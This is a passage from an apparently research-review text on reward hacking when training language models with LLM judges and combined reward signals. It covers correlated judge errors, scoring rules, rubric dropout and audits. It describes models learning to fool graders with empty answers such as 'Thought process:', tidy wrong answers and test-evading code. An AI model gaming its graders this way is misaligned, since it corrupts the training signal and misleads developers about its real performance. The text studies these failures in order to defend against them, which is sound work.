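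This happened even though the reward penalised a firm "No" quite heavily. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, averaging the logarithms gives the same result as four probabilities of 31%. A template that fooled all four evaluators therefore received a much higher reward than one that fooled three. But this was one group of small evaluators, and one of them was the model in training, so a more varied group might do better.

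### Nine judges worth two

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which helps to explain the collapse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine frontier models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together, averaged 0.391 across all pairs of models.

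Suppose that k judges each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the total by k², so the variance of the panel's error is

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k.

A panel of n judges with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the real panel is worth:

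n = k/[1 + (k − 1)r].

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9/4.128, or 2.18. It gives 1.95 for five judges and 2.37 for twenty. However many judges are added, the result stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

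A third of the items came from those the human annotators disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli got a similar result when judges chose the better of two answers, a task much closer to grading. On that task, the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent judges.

### What training does to shared mistakes

Suppose that two graders each pass 10% of bad answers, and that an answer must satisfy both. If their errors are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad answers get through. If each grader passes a share p and their errors have correlation r, the share that gets through is

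p² + rp(1 − p).

With Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, both graders pass 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, of bad answers. The second grader catches more than half of the bad answers that the first one passes, but it would catch nine in ten if their errors were independent.

Even 4.5% is too optimistic for training, because it describes the bad answers that the model writes beforehand. Training makes accepted answers more common, including the bad ones that both graders accept. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training doubles the odds that a bad answer is one that passes. The share of bad answers that pass then grows like this:

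| Rounds of training | One grader | Two graders, correlation 0.391 | Two graders, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 78% | 60% | 24% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

Here the second grader delays the growth by just over one round if its errors are correlated with the first grader's, and by about three and a half rounds if they are independent. It would prevent the growth entirely only if the two graders never accepted the same bad answer.

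Real false-pass rates also climb during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained a small model on mathematics with Llama-3.2-3B as the only judge. The judge passed 45% of the model's wrong answers before training and 91% after 100 steps.

The table leaves out correct answers, which can earn most of the reward if the model produces them often enough. This may partly explain why Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, saw hacking only on hard problems, which the model had solved just once or twice in eight attempts before training. They point out that on a hard problem, an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. Group-relative training then reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem.

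### Why a smoother reward didn't help

Averaging several graders mainly removes their random errors, which training can often tolerate anyway. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger can make it collapse. Lv and colleagues trained a model with a grader that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with accurate rewards. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader.

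Random errors can also do harm. Another model in Lv and colleagues' experiment collapsed when the grader reversed 30% of the rewards. But the distinction fits what Rentschler and Roberts saw, which was that using four evaluators reduced the noise in the reward but didn't remove the weakness the evaluators shared.

Disagreement among graders doesn't reveal a shared weakness either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it is impossible to identify an error that affects all graders equally from their scores alone. Suppose five graders all give an answer 0.9. The answer may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and contain a trick that adds 0.5 to every score. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside information.

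Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper bound on how far the score of the best-scoring answer exceeds its true quality, when a model generates K answers and a panel picks one. For normally distributed errors, and leaving aside any bias that affects every answer to a prompt equally, the bound is

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. A panel worth 2.18 independent judges has a smaller v than a single judge, but a longer search makes up for it. The bound is the same when one judge picks from 16 answers as when the panel picks from about 420. If the errors of nine judges were truly independent, it would take almost 70 billion answers. Reinforcement learning isn't the same as picking from a fixed list, but it also searches through a great many answers.

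### Do tricks that fool one judge fool others?

The same tricks work on many judges, although some judges are unaffected by tricks that work on most of the others. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty answer on seven judges, which could see the correct answer to each of 471 mathematics problems. Two of the empty answers were a lone opening curly bracket and the words "Thought process:". The table shows how often four of the judges accepted these two as correct.

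| Judge | Curly bracket | "Thought process:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |

If a developer required the first two judges to agree, "Thought process:" would still pass on at least 47% of the problems, because the judges accept it on 86% and 61% of them and those sets must overlap by at least that much. Adding xVerify, the smallest of the four judges, would reduce this to 0.4% or less. Whether any judge on the panel rejects the trick matters much more than the number of judges.

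Which tricks the policy is likely to try also matters. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced each trick before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with hacking, the trick with the highest product took hold first. They trained against one judge at a time, but the same reasoning suggests choosing a second judge that rejects the tricks the policy already produces. They had to plant the tricks because the original model produced them in only 19 of nearly 175,000 answers. The experiment therefore shows which tricks take hold once they are present, but not how often they arise by themselves.

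Similar tricks work on judges from different model families. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%. In another experiment in their survey, simple patterns fooled judges that write out a verdict but not graders that directly output a score. Combining different kinds of grader may therefore help more than combining similar judges from different companies.

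Some exploits are more specific to one grader. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best answer, reward models with different pretraining rated that answer significantly lower than the first model did. Reward models that shared its pretraining rated the answer higher than those with different pretraining. This partial independence explains why mixing pretraining helped, but it did not extend to the lists and long summaries, which also exploited reward models with different pretraining.

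### A stronger judge or more judges?

The evidence favours a stronger judge, though few experiments compare the two choices directly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the three frontier models were rejecting 65% of the newly credited checklist items by the end of training when the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the judge. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, they rejected 15% to 21% throughout. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

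By a rough calculation, adding a second weak judge would reduce undeserved credit less than switching to GPT-OSS-120B. On science items, the rate of undeserved credit was 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Pairing GPT-4o-mini with an equally lenient judge and requiring both to agree would cut its rate to about 10%, assuming the correlation that Kohli measured. Requiring agreement would also reject more answers that deserved credit.

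Asking the same weak judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a majority of five votes from the small Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. In the same paper, stronger judges were much less likely to prefer an answer because of meaningless padding. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used only three reward models because earlier work had found no gain from four or five when computing power was fixed.

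The results of Wang's experiment depended heavily on the choice of judge. The table gives results for a model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems before training. To compare the judges fairly, Wang set each one's threshold so that it initially passed 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed at steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
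| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool. But the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave very different results, so size is a poor predictor across families. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training was a better predictor. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, it correlated at −0.69 with how deeply training fooled the judge.

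No judge in the table raised the model's accuracy for long. Training on the known answers didn't measurably help such a small model either, so the last column mainly shows how much the model got worse under each judge.

A strong judge can make the same kinds of mistake as a weak one, only less often. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that both judges made the same three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, assumed that an answer included something it had left out, and accepted a related point in place of the right one. Adding the weak judge to the strong one might therefore achieve little, although the two could make these mistakes on different answers.

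Changes to the training method can partly make up for a weak judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty on large gradients, which tended to grow when hacking began. With this penalty, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without it.

### The best case for several signals

Several judges are most useful when they look for different things. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges to predict how 14 simulated people would rate an answer. Each judge had separate instructions, such as checking truthfulness, clarity or logical consistency. The average of the ten scores explained 50% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 35% for the best single judge and 58% for a trained combination of the scores.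 The gain over a single judge is large, but nobody was optimising answers to fool the judges.

Using graders from different model families can also reduce favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family, which is a reason to include graders from outside the policy's family.

The clearest recent benefit during training comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A single judge marks every item on a checklist, but the reward at each training step counts only a random selection of them. All the answers in a group are scored on the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one item every time. The researchers describe the changing selections as an implicit ensemble, which needs no extra calls to the judge.

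They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. With the full checklist, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by 21.5 percentage points at step 600. When they left about half of the items out of the reward at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. It averaged 57.4% over the last 200 steps, compared with 50.4% with the full checklist. The gain on medical questions was only 2 points.

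Varying the signals slowed the decline but didn't stop it. GPT-4o-mini still graded every item, and a trick that fooled it on most of the checklist would have worked whichever items counted.

Checklists can also contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method much as correlated judges weaken a panel. Suppose three items ask for almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out. All three disappear together in only 12.5% of steps, so a trick that satisfies them still earns some reward in the other 87.5%. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar items and kept or removed each group as a whole, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%. Grouping improved the stronger judge's score further at the same overall dropout rate.

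## Does it matter how the signals are combined?

Yes, the same three signals can reward a wrong answer more than a right one under one rule and less under another. If a developer adds the scores, a model can make up for a wrong answer by doing well on something easier. It can't do this if the other scores count only when the answer is correct. However, stricter rules reject more good answers and leave more problems from which the model learns nothing.

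Suppose a developer scores each answer to a mathematics problem 0 or 1 for correctness, format and length, in that order. The table includes an answer that is wrong but tidy, [0, 1, 1], one that is right but untidy, [1, 0, 0], and one that is right and tidy, [1, 1, 1].

| Rule | Wrong but tidy | Right but untidy | Right and tidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the scores | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Add them only if the answer is correct | 0 | 1 | 3 |
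| Take the lowest score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Use one score at random (average reward) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Every rule for combining the signals ranks an answer that is both right and tidy first, so the choice of rule matters most when the model rarely produces one. In that case, adding the scores reinforces the wrong answer. If the lowest score is used instead, the model learns nothing, because the answers all get the same score and group-relative training responds only to differences within a group.

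### How adding scores made a model less accurate

When scores are added together, a model can earn a higher total while giving fewer correct answers. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of equally weighted scores for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which raised the combined format and length score from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2.

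A model can learn a format much faster than it can learn mathematics, so the easy scores rise first. Once well-formatted wrong answers fill the groups, training has few correct answers to reinforce, and recovery is hard.

The problem was how much a tidy format could compensate for a wrong answer in the combined reward. Better graders wouldn't have helped, because all three signals worked as intended. Wrong answers didn't pass the correctness check, and the format and length scores measured what they were supposed to.

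The training algorithm and the model also mattered. With equal weights, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after GRPO. It fell only to 54.3% after PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, and to 52.5% after a variant of GRPO that standardises each score separately before adding the scores together. A different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under GRPO with equal weights. Adding scores is therefore risky, but it doesn't always cause a collapse.

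### Giving more weight to the score that lags

Yuan and colleagues' remedy changes the weights during training:

1. Keep a running average of each score, and track how much the score varies and whether it is rising.
2. Calculate three factors for each score. They are larger if the score is below the average of all the scores, if it varies a lot for its size, and if it has stopped rising.
3. Multiply the three factors together, then rescale the results so that the weights average 1.
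4. Use these weights for the next training step, and repeat.

For a score with running average μ, standard deviation σ and latest change Δ, the three factors are

softplus(5(m − μ)), 1 + σ/μ and softplus(−5Δ),

where m is the average of all the scores. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large.

Suppose the running averages are 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for both format and length, and none is changing. The weights are then 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 for each of the others. The wrong but tidy answer now scores 0.27, and the right but untidy one scores 2.73.

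The remedy made the model more accurate than it had been before training:

| Weights | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 86.4% | 55.3% | 26.0% | 55.9% |
| Fixed and equal | 72.0% | 33.8% | 6.8% | 37.5% |
| Fixed, with double weight on correctness | 80.2% | 45.4% | 12.2% | 45.9% |
| Adjusted during training | 86.6% | 63.6% | 32.0% | 60.7% |

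In the example, doubling the weight on correctness only produces a tie between the two answers, because correctness then counts as much as format and length together. A higher fixed weight would put the right answer ahead, but Yuan and colleagues don't report testing one. The table therefore shows only that adjusting the weights beat two fixed choices.

The choice of weights matters less when the scores rise together. In a test on open-ended questions, helpfulness, correctness and coherence were closely correlated, and adjusting the weights raised the average score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

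Adjusting the weights also assumes that each signal is sound. Yang and colleagues tried another method, which gives more weight to the checklist items on which answers in a group differ most. On medical questions, a stronger judge scored the resulting model at 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% when the weights stayed fixed. They suggest that the method may have put more weight on the items the model was learning to game.

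Adding a weak signal to a good one can also make the result worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a strong reward model that gives one overall score with a weaker one that scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The combination resisted hacking during reinforcement learning, but it did worse than an ordinary single-score reward model at picking the best of many answers. Training both kinds of score on one shared network worked better in both tests.

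### Making the other scores depend on correctness

A gate makes one score conditional on another. In the example, format and length count only if the answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns nothing.

A gate can fail to block bad work if another grader gives partial credit to work that fails the gate. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that trains a model to write small software tools. The model writes a function and a description of how other models should call it. If the description names a function that isn't in the code, the tool is useless. A rule-based check gave such tools zero, but a model judge only halved their scores.

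The judge's score had a weight of 0.5 in the total. A broken tool that the judge scored 0.4 would therefore get a reward of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 despite failing the check. If the average reward in its group was below 0.2, training would make similar broken tools more common.

In one run, the share of tools that failed the check jumped from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6. Partial credit can't have caused this directly, because in that run the system discarded failed tools before the judge saw them. Tam and colleagues believe the judge had encouraged code with many helper functions, and the model then lost track of which name to put in the description. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single run of seven steps.

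They advise giving zero for the judge's part whenever the hard check fails, or using the judge only to rank tools that pass. They don't recommend dropping the judge altogether. In the final system, removing it cut accuracy on new kinds of task from 78.3% to 67.8%.

### Confining a soft score to a band

If every answer in a group fails the gate, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. HERO, a method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using a reward model to rank the failed answers. Answers that fail a rule-based check score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers that pass score between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model sets each answer's score within its range, so it cannot raise a failed answer above one that passed.

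Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems that were easy to check. They tested it on four benchmarks that are also easy to check and on HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Accuracy on the four easy-to-check benchmarks | Accuracy on HardVerify-Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Rule-based check alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
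| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The weighted sum used the same two signals but barely improved on the check alone. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, it still reached 60.8% and 69.4%, so most of its advantage over the weighted sum came from the bands.

The bands protect correct answers only when at least one answer in the group passes. If all of them fail, training reinforces answers based only on the reward model's scores. Narrowing the band doesn't reduce the influence of these scores, because GRPO normally divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. This could be dangerous, since the reward model was easy to hack. When it was the only reward on hard-to-check problems, accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step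 150.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the second signal an even smaller role. When some answers to a problem are right and others wrong, training uses only the check on the final answer. When all are wrong, it switches to the second signal, a model that scores each reasoning step. Training then credits each step with its own score and those of all later steps, so a step earns more if good reasoning follows it.

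The researchers also removed the gate, which let them test its effect. These are averages over six benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Final-answer check alone | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when every answer fails the check | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step credit, without the gate | 21.7% |
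| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate turned a harmful signal into a slightly helpful one with either way of using the step scores. The benefit was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, where VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the final-answer result to every step's score without a gate, but giving that result more weight brought no consistent improvement.

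### Taking the lowest score

In the formal model of gaming, taking the lower of two scores beat a plain average when both signals measured the same thing on the same scale. The two cautious rules that Coste and colleagues used for groups of reward models suit that situation. One takes the lowest score in the group, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

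Suppose that three reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another answer 0.6 each. The first answer has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60. The second ranks higher under the lowest-score rule, by 0.6 to 0.2, and under the penalty rule, by 0.60 to 0.54 if the penalty equals the variance. Ranking the second answer higher is sensible because all three models are meant to measure the same quality, so a score of 0.2 suggests that the other two may have scored the first answer too highly.

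When signals measure different qualities, such as format and correctness, a low score on one doesn't suggest that the other is mistaken. Taking the lowest score then treats a failure on any signal as equally serious, which is reasonable for requirements that an answer must meet but not for a preference about length.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a single reward model can also be trained to score answers cautiously. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) picks out answers that a reward model scores highly, then trains it to score them lower while still predicting people's recorded preferences.

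Multiplying scores, like taking the lowest one, doesn't help against a trick that raises them all. In VeriGate's comparison run, one bad step should have sharply lowered the product of the step scores, yet the product rose quickly while accuracy on hard problems stayed nearly flat. The model being trained wrote long, orderly solutions whose steps received high scores from the scoring model. On the hard problems, the scoring model used in training gave these solutions an average of 0.51, but a different step-scoring model gave them only 0.03.

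### Caps and minimum standards

A developer can also limit how much any one score contributes. In the example, if the format and length scores stopped adding reward once 90% of answers were tidy, the model could gain more reward only by answering more questions correctly.

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed caps of this kind in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), because a higher score tends to mean better quality only up to a point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find that point for a single reward model. Researchers train models to maximise the reward and compare the models' scores with those from a stronger evaluator. They repeat this several times, choose the most cautious cap, and train a new model only up to that cap.

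With several components, each needs its own cap, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right caps depend on how the components are correlated. Training then adjusts the weight on each component automatically, so a score that has reached its cap no longer drives learning. However, a developer needs a trustworthy evaluator to set the caps.

A bounded reward has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes rewarding each answer by the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer. If the reward model scores the answer 2 points above the reference, this probability is 88%. At 5 points it is 99.3%, and at 10 points it is almost 100%. Widening the margin from 5 to 10 points therefore adds less than one percentage point to the reward, so training does little to encourage further exploitation of the reward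 model.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form of minimum standards, in which training maximises one main objective while the others must reach set levels. Suppose that correctness is the main objective and that at least 80% of answers must be tidy. If 95% already are, the weight on tidiness falls towards zero, and a correct but untidy answer scores higher than a wrong but tidy one. If only half are tidy, the weight rises until more are. Because the minimum applies to the average across answers, a correct answer doesn't lose all its reward just for being untidy.

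In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reward was a helpfulness score minus a weight times a harm score. The paper compared seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 with an adjustable weight of this kind, which rose when the model was too harmful and fell when it met the safety standard. Very low fixed weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and very high ones did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

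### What strict rules cost

Gates, minimum scores and other strict rules can reject good answers. If three graders each accept 90% of correct answers and their errors are independent, all three accept only 73%.

Some graders reject far more than that. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, often because the same answer can take several forms. The checkers accepted at most 1.6% of wrong answers, but only 10%, 39% and 68% of correct ones. With the strictest checker as a gate, nine in ten correct answers would earn no more than wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

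HERO reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, the reward model can still rank it above other rejected answers, though never above one that passed. When Tao and colleagues trained a model with HERO on problems that the checker handled badly, it scored 56.8% on the easy-to-check benchmarks, only slightly better than the 55.1% it reached with the reward model alone. Training with the checker alone left it at 47.4%, just below its starting point of 48.2%.

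Strict rules also leave more groups in which every answer gets zero. If each answer has a chance p of passing and a group contains G answers, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^G.

If the model generates answers in groups of eight and each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail in 66% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If an extra requirement halves the chance of passing to 2.5%, the figure rises to 82%.

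Even with a single check, a model can get every answer to a problem wrong. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, this happened to the smaller model on 46% of the prompts in one standard problem set and 83% in a harder one. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 40% and 78%. Adding a strict second condition may therefore stop the model from learning on the problems where it most needs to improve.

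### Hiding which signals count

An overseer can hide which signals will count instead of combining them all. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. An employee has two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier for him. If he knows exactly how the employer will calculate his pay, he can concentrate on the task that pays best for the least effort, but if he doesn't know which task will count more, he has a reason to work on both.

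Suppose an employee has ten hours and produces 1.2 units an hour on task A or 1 unit an hour on task B. The employer secretly tosses a coin to decide which task to pay for, at $1 a unit. If the employee spends all his time on A, he earns either $12 or nothing, an average of $6. If he divides his time equally, he earns either $6 or $5, an average of $5.50. An employee who cares only about his average pay will spend all ten hours on A, but one who dislikes risk may accept a lower average to avoid the chance of earning nothing.

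Secrecy therefore works by making it risky to neglect a task. Ederer and colleagues find that it makes the employee balance his effort more evenly but exposes him to more risk, for which the employer has to compensate him. Secrecy is most attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the employee only slightly prefers one. In another version, the employer chooses the pay formula after seeing the results. The employee expects the cheaper formula, which gives more weight to his weaker task, so he has much the same incentive as if only his lowest score counted.

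The argument doesn't carry over directly to AI, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward regardless of risk. In the three-score example, leaving out one score at random wouldn't help the correct but untidy answer, which would lose 2 to 0 when correctness was left out and tie 1 to 1 otherwise.

### Why random checklists can still help

Rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of a checklist at each training step, nevertheless slowed reward hacking in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They suggest a different explanation, based on how steady the reward is.

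Suppose that two answers have equal leads over the rest of their group on the full checklist. One is slightly ahead on ten items, and the other is far ahead on a single item. If training leaves out each item with probability f, both leads shrink on average to 1 − f of their original size. But the variance of an answer's lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² d_k²,

where w_k is the weight of item k and d_k is how far the answer is above or below the group's average on that item. Squaring makes one large lead count for much more than ten small ones. With half of the items left out, the broad lead is usually close to half its original size, while the narrow one is either all there or gone. Training should therefore reinforce a trick that satisfies one item less steadily than a general improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

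Near-duplicate items weaken this effect, and some checklists contain many of them. One medical checklist, about an elbow injury common in young children, had four differently worded items on why they are prone to it, one of which required the exact phrase "ligament laxity". When the researchers dropped each group of similar items together, the scores given by a stronger judge rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes.

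Randomly selecting checklist items slowed the decline but did not stop it. When the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data, the model trained with half the items left out stayed ahead of the one trained on all of them.

Leaving out more items isn't always better. On medical questions, the stronger judge gave a score late in training of 28.2% with the full checklist, 30.1% with half of the items left out and 27.7% with 60% left out. These differences are small, and each comes from a single run. But a decline at 60% makes sense, because the remaining items may no longer cover everything a good answer needs.

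## How much do occasional checks by a stronger signal add?

A few reliable checks can reduce hacking more than several extra gameable signals, provided that the penalty for a caught hack outweighs the reward from uncaught ones. In one experiment, giving the grader the right answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented a collapse in accuracy. In another, checking a random third of the accepted answers barely reduced hacking, but checking a third chosen by a simple rule almost eliminated it.

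Economists call such a check an audit, meaning a costly, more reliable check that the overseer applies to only some cases.

### When does cheating pay?

The standard economic account of audits comes from Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, who treat hiding income as a gamble. A taxpayer who hides some income saves tax on it at the rate t if nobody notices. With probability p, the tax authority finds the hidden income and charges a penalty rate θ on it, which is higher than t. Hiding at least a little income pays if

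t > pθ.

Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Compared with declaring the income, someone who hides $1,000 gains $300 if the authority misses it and loses $300 if the authority finds it, so hiding it pays unless the chance of detection is at least one half. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, also uses a penalty of twice the tax and observes that realistic audit rates are well below 10%. At a 10% chance of detection, hiding the $1,000 gains $240 on average, and the penalty would have to be ten times the tax to deter it.

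Taken literally, this condition implies that almost everyone cheats. Sandmo explains that people don't because they may overestimate the chance of an audit, some would feel guilty, and employers report wages, which makes hiding them pointless. Guilt and exaggerated fear have no counterpart in a training update, which depends only on the scores that answers receive. The simple condition may therefore fit AI training better than it fits people.

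The chance of detection can also depend on how many others cheat. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) assumes that incomes are either high or low, and that auditors check only people who report a low one. Suppose half of taxpayers have low incomes, the authority can audit 30% of taxpayers, and a 50% chance of an audit is enough to deter cheating. If everyone is honest, half of taxpayers report a low income and each faces a 60% chance of an audit, so cheating doesn't pay. If everyone with a high income cheats, all taxpayers report a low income, so the chance falls to 30% and cheating pays.

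Honesty can easily break down even when the audit budget is large enough to sustain it. Auditing honest people costs money and finds nothing, so an authority that decides after seeing the returns would prefer not to audit them. Graetz and colleagues find that, once they account for this, everyone who can cheat generally does so if the budget is too small for the audits the authority wants to make. An AI developer can avoid both problems by writing the audit rule into the training code and letting the number of checks grow with the number of accepted answers.

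### Known answers on 1% of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts tested occasional checks in the mathematics experiments where four evaluators had failed to prevent a collapse. The model graded its own solutions, but for a small share of prompts the grading instructions included the correct answer. When that share was 10%, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. When it was 1%, or about one prompt in each batch of 96, accuracy fell only slightly.

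This is a striking result for so little information, but it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model tested on grade-school mathematics, where every answer is a single number. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchored the evaluator's standard of correctness. This is possible because the model in training was also the evaluator, so each update changed both. It wouldn't happen with a separate evaluator that stays fixed.

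Moya and colleagues also reduced hacking with random audits in the task where a model learned to copy flawed hints. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers ended up correct, compared with 2.2% without audits and 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. Their method uses the audits to estimate which change to the model would make hacks rarer, then removes any part of that change that would affect how many answers the grader accepts. If the grader accepts as many answers as before and fewer of them are hacks, more of them must be correct. The method works only if this correction is stronger than the grader's push towards hacks.

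### Which answers should a developer check?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared three ways of allocating the same audit budget. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with weaker tests that the model had already learned to get around. At the start, 24% of its answers were hacks. A stronger check, the full set of real tests for each problem, could distinguish hacks from correct solutions.

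At each of 40 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers ran the stronger check on about a third of the answers that had passed the cheap one. An answer that passed scored 3.5, an ordinary failure scored 0.5 and a caught hack scored −2.5. Only the choice of answers to check differed:

| Answers checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| Whole groups, those with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |
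| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| None | 53% |

The first method brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once hacking stopped.

It did not make the model better at programming. With both of the first two methods, 33–43% of late answers were correct, so the answers that would have been hacks mostly became honest failures, which is still an improvement because a developer can see them. With random checks, the model attempted the trick in 84–95% of its answers, including nearly all of the correct ones.

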